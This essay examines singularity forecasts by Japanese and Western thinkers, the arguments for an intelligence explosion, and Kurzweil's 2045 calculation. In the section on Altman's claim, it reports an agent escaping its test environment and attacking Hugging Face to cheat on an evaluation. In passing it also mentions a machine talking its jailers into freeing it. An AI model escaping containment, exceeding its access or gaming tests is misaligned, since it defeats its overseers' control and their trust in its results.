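# Japanese experts' predictions of the technological singularity and the arguments for an intelligence explosion

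## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself, making the future beyond that point impossible to forecast. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop giving answers. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers, chiefly the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, tied the idea to machines that design better machines. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, and in Japan the whole subject is known as the "2045 problem" after his date. Since 2012 Japanese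 scientists, economists and company heads have forecast a singularity, moved the date earlier or denied that it will come, though they have not always meant the same thing by the word.

### The basic terms

Most of the AI in use when the Japanese debate began did one job, such as finding web pages or, in the case of Apple's voice assistant Siri, recognising speech. Hitachi's account of a 2016 lecture event contrasted this specialised AI with general AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would handle all kinds of intellectual work as a human brain does. Fortune (2025) gave the common definition of AGI as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human can. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field.

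Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then makes the next improvement. A program need not rewrite itself while it runs, as long as each generation builds the next. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined full recursive self-improvement as the point where AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not reached that point by August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

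An intelligence explosion is the run of ever faster gains that could follow once AI can improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, however, a self-improving system slows down. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because each round only requires training a new model, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building new factories. If the software loop is too weak to sustain an explosion by itself, adding AI-driven progress in chip technology, and then in chip production, might still be enough.

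Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, though a June article in Fortune (2025) described it as the moment when AI begins to self-improve. The article added that people in the field argue over "slow" and "fast" versions. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from whether an explosion happens. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

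### Overtaking, unpredictability and merging

People use "singularity" for at least three events: AI surpasses human ability, progress becomes impossible to forecast, or people merge with machines. In *The 2045 Problem*, the astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda (2014) combines the first two, reporting Kurzweil's forecast that computers will surpass humankind around 2045 and adding that human history is unpredictable after that. But AI could surpass human ability while daily life went on much as before, so a further argument is needed to show why the future would become unpredictable.

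Masahiko Tsukamoto, a computer scientist at Kobe University, introduced a special issue of the magazine of Japan's main computing society with *The Future of Humanity and ICT* (2015). He argued that once computers, or people enhanced by computers, are more intelligent than humanity has been so far, that intelligence will itself advance science and technology. Progress would then accelerate sharply, and scientific problems that had looked hopeless would be solved within a few years. He identified the singularity with this acceleration, and held that it must follow if machines can surpass people at all.

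Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, rejected that inference. In NIRA's *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a set of interviews from a Tokyo policy institute, he defined the singularity as a scenario in which "AI creates AI". He found this hard to imagine even if AI surpassed the human brain, because AI is a subsystem of human society in which people set a purpose and AI finds a good way to achieve it. Neither man's argument is fully convincing. Tsukamoto does not address the experiments and factories that progress also needs, however clever the scientist. Matsuo's premise may well be true, but it does not rule out the scenario, since people can choose better AI as the purpose. By 2026 they had done so. Axios reported that OpenAI had recruited Lilian Weng to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, and that the startup Discovery Loop planned to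 apply its automated research system to its own AI architectures first.

Kurzweil instead predicts that humans will merge with machines. As Matsuda (2012) summarised it for Japanese readers in *The Technological Singularity*, robots the size of molecules will travel through the blood vessels and link the brain to outside computers, enormously increasing human intelligence. People would then be part of the superhuman intelligence rather than left behind by it. Japanese business writing also uses the term more loosely. In the introduction to Tomohiro Inoue, Kazunori Saito and colleagues' *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?* (2017), a panel discussion, machines that surpass humans are only one element of the singularity, and its essence is "exponential thinking", a mindset for disruptive innovation. In this sense, the singularity is not an event that can be predicted for a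 date such as 2045.

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity by their arguments: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The forum LessWrong associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The strong forms of these schools conflict. Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves and is therefore predictable, while the Event Horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole from beyond which no information returns, holds that prediction will fail. A forecaster who uses a curve to date the singularity but claims that everything after that date is unknowable needs to explain what happens to the curve at that point.

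### Three kinds of growth

That account depends on the kind of growth curve. With exponential growth, a quantity doubles in a fixed time. With double-exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date. The table shows each curve over five years, starting from 1.

| Year (t) | Exponential: 2^t | Double-exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic: 5 / (5 − t) |
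|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 30 | about 490 million | 50 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no finite value |

For the first four years, the hyperbolic column grows the slowest of the three. Even at year 4.9 it is only at 50, while the double-exponential column is near half a billion. But it reaches 500 at year 4.99 and 5,000 at year 4.999, and at year 5 the formula divides by zero. Only this curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. The double-exponential curve is very steep, but it has a finite value at every date.

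The three kinds of growth differ in how the percentage growth rate responds to the size already reached. In the exponential case, the rate stays constant. In the double-exponential case, it rises slowly, with the logarithm of the size. In the hyperbolic case, it rises in proportion to the size, and the curve in the table follows dx/dt = x²/5. The first doubling takes 2.5 years, the next 1.25 and the next 0.625, and this endless series of halving intervals adds up to exactly five years. An AI whose research speed rose in proportion to its own ability, with nothing else holding it back, would follow such a curve. No physical quantity becomes infinite, and chips, energy or experiments would run short first. The formula must therefore break down by the finite date, and it can't predict what comes afterwards.

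An exponential curve, by contrast, has no special point. It appears to have a "knee" where it turns upward, but redrawing the graph at a different scale moves the knee. Anyone who expects exponential progress and names a year for the singularity therefore needs a separate threshold, such as when computers match the human brain.

### Claims that the singularity has already arrived

One could argue that machines overtook people long ago. Osamu Sakura, a University of Tokyo scholar of science and society who trained in evolutionary biology, appeared in NIRA's 2015 collection under the heading "The reversal has already happened". He meant physical abilities. Cars move faster than people, aircraft fly, and computers calculate far faster and more accurately than any person. He thought that AI might well surpass people in intellect too. He saw this as one more result of a long history of technology,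 and saw no reason to assume hostility between humans and machines. His view falls well short of predicting a singularity, since if tools have always outdone people at something, their doing so is weak evidence that a new age has begun.

The Kyoto University philosopher Yasuo Deguchi starts from the same example of the car but draws a more dramatic conclusion. The introduction to Hitachi's interview with him, *The Singularity Is Already Here: AI and People from Now On*, describes the singularity as the birth of AI superior to humans, which ChatGPT and other generative AI are said to have brought much closer. Deguchi himself puts it a little more carefully in *How People and AI Should Relate*, a set of slides for a panel of Japan's communications ministry. He writes that the arrival is under way, with machines that exceed people in intellect following those that exceed them in physical abilities.

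Deguchi worries about what he calls "human unemployment". A Western tradition that he traces to Aristotle bases human worth on being the most intelligent agent on Earth, so a more intelligent machine threatens people's reason for being as well as their jobs. Deguchi rejects this tradition, arguing that nobody can perform any bodily act alone. Even riding a bicycle takes the bicycle, its maker, a road and gravity. He bases human worth on this shared inability, which no advance in AI can remove. His argument depends on machines outranking people in intellect, not on machines improving themselves or the future becoming impossible to forecast. In the slides, he asserts that premise more than he demonstrates it.

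The most widely reported claim that the singularity has arrived came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that, days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk declared the singularity on X in response to a post that mentioned the incident. Altman had explained what he means by the term a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*, which describes a gradual change in which "wonders become routine" and people adapt. He wrote that AI tools already helped researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", while granting that it was not the same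 as an AI that updates its own code autonomously. He also wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. This is a fair description of an exponential, but it holds equally at every point along the curve, so it is no reason to single out July 2026.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered him in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They used Vinge's definition, which requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and improve itself repeatedly. They pointed out that a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Models do generate training data and write code for the software around them, but only in a loop that people start. The point about people starting the loop is stronger than the one about fixed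 parameters, because a model that never changes could still design and train its successor.

They rejected the comparison with human intelligence altogether. There is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", they wrote, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This weakens loose claims that AI is "smarter than us", including Deguchi's. It does not apply to a definition like Good's, which needs no common scale because it requires a machine to far surpass people in all intellectual activities.

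Other critics applied different tests. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, an IT advisory firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a test environment would be one part of a singularity, but that the other part, an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, "didn't happen at all". OpenAI was able to shut the models down. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the company heads had defined the word, and then considered several possible definitions. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with computers, and can still see some way ahead. To judge whether AI equals the best humans, he used a list of ten feats he had drawn up for a bet 18 months earlier, and counted at most two successes. New models could weaken that part of his case most easily, as his points about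 merging and the off switch do not depend on the count. By early August, Axios reported, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

In remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone inside a singularity would notice, just as a person falling into a black hole feels nothing when crossing the event horizon. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said current AI can't keep learning, so working with it is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. If Bostrom is right that people wouldn't notice a singularity, ordinary life in 2026 neither refutes nor supports Altman's claim. Because the claim is compatible with both normality and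 upheaval, it is not very informative without a way to test it.

### Who speaks as an expert in Japan

The Japanese forecasters have very different kinds of expertise. Matsuo and Koichi Takahashi, of the research institute RIKEN, are AI researchers. Takahashi appeared on stage at the 2016 event with the economist Tomohiro Inoue. Matsuda, who did much to publicize the 2045 problem, is an astrophysicist. Motoaki Saito designs chips and supercomputers, and according to the advertising company Dentsu, he spoke at a 2015 singularity conference right after a session with Matsuo. Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, is an investor, and his company has invested in the technology whose future he predicts.

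## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

Most forecasts of a singularity build on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could do all intellectual work better than people, including designing machines. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, who was much more pessimistic about the outcome, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterward. The argument depends mostly on the assumption, which neither man defended at length, that a better machine will find the next improvement about as easily as people found the last one.

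### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition.

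Good (1962) had described the steps more fully three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then advance faster than ever before.

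Good also described ways this process could fail. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case computers would be able to translate languages and write uninspired poetry but not go much further. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

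Good guessed in 1962, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. He based his estimate of its cost on the number of neurons in the brain, but he gave no basis for the year. His guess about the method was much more accurate. He thought the machine might need partly random networks doing many calculations in parallel, and that people would train it by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. The missed dates are not evidence against the explosion itself, since Good claimed only that it would follow once the machine existed.

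### Vinge's four routes and his window

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. After that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He gave four routes to it:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
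- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the computer route requires anything like Good's machine. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely much easier than building an AI from scratch, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. Among other projects, he suggested allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments.

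Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, the trend from which Kurzweil later derived his date of 2045. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware performance would instead level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex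 work of chip design.

Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to test every design in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way. The analogy makes a large jump in speed plausible, but it gives little evidence of how many further jumps would follow.

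Vinge also thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect governments to prevent such machines, because he thought all advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that banning them in one place "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

### The argument in four premises

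Neither author set the reasoning out as a formal argument. It can be rebuilt like this:

1. People build a machine that matches them at designing intelligent machines.
2. That machine, or a modest extension of it, can design a machine better than itself.
3. The gains repeat from one generation to the next without shrinking too fast.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as a war, a ban or a shortage of energy, stops it.

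If all four hold, machines will come to far surpass people at designing machines, and at whatever other abilities improve along with that one.

In *The Singularity*, the Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined a very similar argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades after AI+, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. One of his reasons for expecting AI was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040 but thought it more likely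 than not by 2100.

Good made the step from AI to AI+ look more automatic than it is. He began with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, but a machine that only equals its designers might be unable to design anything more intelligent than itself. Chalmers answered that people will probably create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having babies is not such a method, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer is not extendible by itself either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which fits Chalmers's prediction.

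Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objected to this step. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but speech recognition does not help anyone invent a better learning algorithm, and people had made all the improvements to deep learning. People also find it far easier to get better at one task than at learning in general.

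In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but replied that a superintelligent machine is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. Including research ability in the definition makes the explosion easier to derive but the first such machine harder to build. Walsh's examples have dated more than his distinction has. A speech recogniser could not work on its own design, whereas language models already do parts of the work of building their successors, and how much of that work they can take over is an empirical question.

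The argument depends mainly on the premise that the gains repeat. Good's reasoning establishes part of this. If a machine designs better than any person, it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. But each successor might be only slightly more intelligent. To get to AI++, Chalmers needed what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He described it as the "most crucial assumption in the argument". The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached, which would take 49 generations if AI++ requires a hundred times human ability and each generation adds 10 percent.

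In support, he pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was rather small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. One example is weak evidence for a law about all minds, and Turing also had a century of mathematical logic to build on.

Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was more likely to stop this loop than any limit within it. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors was against their interests, as Good had worried a selfish machine would. When Chalmers discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then get there first. This is Vinge's argument from competition. It makes a ban by one country unlikely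 to last, but it does not rule out an agreement between countries or a disaster that stops the work.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The idea of an intelligence "explosion" assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale would not, however, change what the machines could do. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, so he limited his claim to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence.

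A deeper version of the objection is that there is no single ability to measure. Chalmers answered it by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version starts with any capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming ability might be one such capacity. It then assumes that large enough gains in G always bring some gain in H, another capacity that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have, G will explode, and so will H.

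This defeats the purely conceptual objection but narrows the conclusion to the abilities that correlate with G. Chalmers left open which ones those are, though he found a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against the picture of AI climbing steadily from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. It builds on the idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. A savant that excelled at AI research could still set off an explosion, though perhaps one that didn't extend to many human abilities.

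François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, went further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He wrote that a human brain is specialised in being human and might not survive a few days in an octopus's body.

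Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, his own research institute. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and in nearly all of them, unlike ours, the past is no guide to the future. Someone who has watched a coin of unknown bias land heads 150 times and tails 75 times does well to expect heads about two thirds of the time, and the same rule works for a coin with any other bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule would miss, so the person is the more general predictor. Humans have likewise solved problems that octopuses have not, such as reaching the Moon. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point, because a theorem about average performance across all conceivable problems does not limit performance on the problems in this world.

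### Whether the brain is the bottleneck

Chollet's stronger argument was that most of human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in brains. Children who grow up outside human society do not acquire language, and a clever person born 10,000 years ago had no books to learn from. Improving the brain alone, in his view, is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. Just as no single person could build an AI more intelligent than a human, he argued, no single AI will build one more intelligent than itself. If brainpower were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems and taking over the world.

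Yudkowsky replied that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but that doesn't show whether humans can. He also disputed the idea that skill must come from an accumulated culture, citing the program AlphaGo Zero. In three days of playing against itself, it surpassed all the knowledge of the board game Go that human players had built up over generations.

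The example is less general than he suggested. Go can be played entirely inside a computer, and the rules determine the winner immediately, but a new AI design has to be trained and tested, which takes chips and time. AI research is still closer to Go than most sciences are, since its experiments also run on computers and many of them produce a score.

The useful question is how much faster research would go if only the thinking sped up. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who had to share ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments. He thought that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed up progress fivefold at most. Chollet maintained that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which implies almost no speedup from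 faster thinking. No definition of intelligence will settle their disagreement, but people can measure at least part of the speedup both men were guessing at.

In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet called self-improvement in systems "absolutely a real thing", but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, which according to The Decoder aims to build AI that improves itself through experience. That aim is consistent with his argument, which was against an intelligence explosion rather than self-improvement itself.

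### Whether each step is harder than the last

Even with all the resources it needed, a machine might make the easy improvements first and gain less from later ones. Walsh gave the example of a machine whose first gain is half its starting intelligence and whose later gains are each half the one before. It could improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Chalmers considered a similar pattern, with gains of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the self-improvement loop.

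Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... shrink, but their sum eventually exceeds any given number. The table compares the three patterns, each with a first gain of 10 percent, and shows ability as a multiple of its starting level.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
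|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | about 13,800 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Yampolskiy's mathematics is right, but it does little to support his side. In the middle row, ability grows without limit, yet reaching 100 times the starting level takes about 6 × 10^19 generations. An explosion requires gains that shrink far more slowly.

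Faster hardware would help only in part. Suppose each generation takes two years by the designer's own clock, and each new designer runs twice as fast as the last. The intervals then keep halving, as on the hyperbolic curve, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. In the bottom row, all those generations together would still yield a gain of just 21 percent. Walsh made the same point with a dog that thinks faster but still cannot play chess. He took the dog from Vinge, who had used it to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. The weak kind could still matter a great deal. Vinge thought a prisoner whose mind ran a million times faster than the jailers' would eventually talk them into opening the door.

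Both sides used history as evidence of how fast real gains shrink. Chollet argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better tools, yet its progress is roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy. He cited the exponential growth of the world economy as proof that feedback loops need not weaken and stop.

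Neither example shows whether improvements in AI would add to research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on. The world economy grew partly because it had more and more workers and machines, so it could have grown even if each improvement was harder to find than the last. Science progressed steadily while the number of scientists grew rapidly, which suggests that discoveries did get harder. But an AI that is good at research, unlike a good physicist, can be copied as many times as there are chips to run it.

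Walsh doubted that they would, but in 2016 he still predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". The philosopher David Thorstad went further in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), calling the growth assumptions behind an explosion scientifically implausible and arguing that Chalmers's defence of them fails. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on using intelligence to make more intelligence, and classed it as an open problem. Economists and AI researchers have since begun to estimate those returns from data on AI software.

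## Kurzweil: computing power and the date 2045

Ray Kurzweil developed early systems for recognising printed text and speech and later became a researcher at Google. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI for 2029, and his 2005 book set the singularity at 2045. He extrapolates the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys, so his forecast is easier to check than those of Good and Vinge, who reasoned mainly about what a very intelligent machine could do. At the end of 2025, AI chips delivered about a hundredth of the computing per dollar that he had expected by 2020. At the current rate of improvement, the condition he set for 2045 would be met in the 2090s. His date for human-level AI has held up much better, though cheap chips contributed less to this than he expected.

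### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is the claim that technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. Kurzweil (2001) explained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that engineers use today's computers to design better ones, which therefore arrive sooner. A technology that becomes cheaper and more useful also attracts more money, which speeds up the exponential growth itself. He sees the same process in biology, where early life took billions of years to evolve but *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, but he did not define a unit for measuring progress.

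Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, and Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019. He argued that every method of computing follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, at which point a new method takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and three-dimensional chips would be the sixth.

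Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale his points curved upwards, so growth was faster than exponential. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

He explained the curve with a small model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the money spent on computing:

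- V = c₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c₂NV, so knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people pay for.

If N is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, Kurzweil's equations, correctly solved, give a double exponential. He made an algebra error, so his printed solution has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly.

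The model contains no human researchers, and discoveries never get harder to make. Doubling the computing power always doubles the rate at which knowledge is produced. This assumption about chips is much the same as Chalmers's proportionality thesis about minds. Kurzweil called his version conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. That is a good reason to expect large gains from each innovation, but it doesn't show how hard the next one will be to find.

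### Human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast depended on both hardware and software. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. By 2005 he was using 10^16, and *The Singularity Is Near*, published that year, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and that a computer that fast would cost about $1,000 by 2020. He was nearly right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer reached 10^16 in 2011.

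He always called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. With the hardware and software, he predicted, engineers would build a machine that passed the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and Kurzweil considers their version of the test much harder than most.

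*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, identifies a gap in that argument. Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never compared that growth with the growth in hardware, so he could not show that the software would be ready in time. Neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole brain. Developers built today's language models by training networks on vast amounts of text, which Kurzweil had mentioned in 2001 as an alternative. He expected that computers would understand what they read by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

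### The 2045 calculation

Because his curve does not single out any year, Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. He chose the point at which a year's production of computers is a billion times as powerful as all human brains. The calculation runs as follows:

1. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines.
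3. Each year's new machines therefore perform 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations per second.
4. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each perform 10^26.
5. The ratio is 10^35 / 10^26, or one billion.

The first step requires faster growth than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil usually cites. Going from 10^16 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. Yearly doubling would not reach 10^26 until 2053, so the date of 2045 depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

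The predicted date is less sensitive to the brain estimate than one might expect. Kurzweil acknowledged that some estimates were 100 times lower than his, and the minority at Vinge's workshop would have put the figure far higher. The table shows how many years the date moves if the estimate is wrong by a given factor, with a lower estimate making the date earlier.

| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.7 years |
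|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6.6 | 5 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 10 years | 13 years | 23 years |
| 1 million times | 19.9 | 15 years | 20 years | 34 years |

Under Kurzweil's projection of computing power, the singularity moves from 2045 to about 2040 if the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, and to about 2050 if it performs 10^18. He was right that even large errors in estimating the brain's speed shift the date by only a few years, provided that computing power doubles as quickly as he assumed. If it doubles every 1.7 years, the same errors shift the date by more than twice as much.

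The billionfold ratio is harder to defend. By the same calculation, the computers built in a single year would match the computing power of all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive if those of the mid-2040s would. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, notes that Kurzweil never explains why the ratio should be a billion instead of a million or a trillion. At his projected rate of growth, a ratio of a million would make the date about seven years earlier.

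### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but described the singularity differently. In 2005 he had defined it as the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, but the new book describes it as people merging with AI. He predicted that during the 2030s people will begin to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". He stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor and that he does not expect infinite rates of change.

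The book also contains figures that undermine the old calculation. Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, adjusted for inflation, and concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". But yearly doubling over that period would have produced a gain of about 262,000 times, which is 23 times the gain he reported. He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. His new chart of the price of computing from 1939 to 2023 shows a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, whereas in 2001 he emphasised that his line curved upwards.

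At sixteen months per doubling, the rise from 10^16 to 10^26 takes 44 years instead of 25, which greatly affects the date. According to Letters from Prometheus, the new book still relies on the falling price of computing but gives no numerical forecast for it.

### How his predictions have scored

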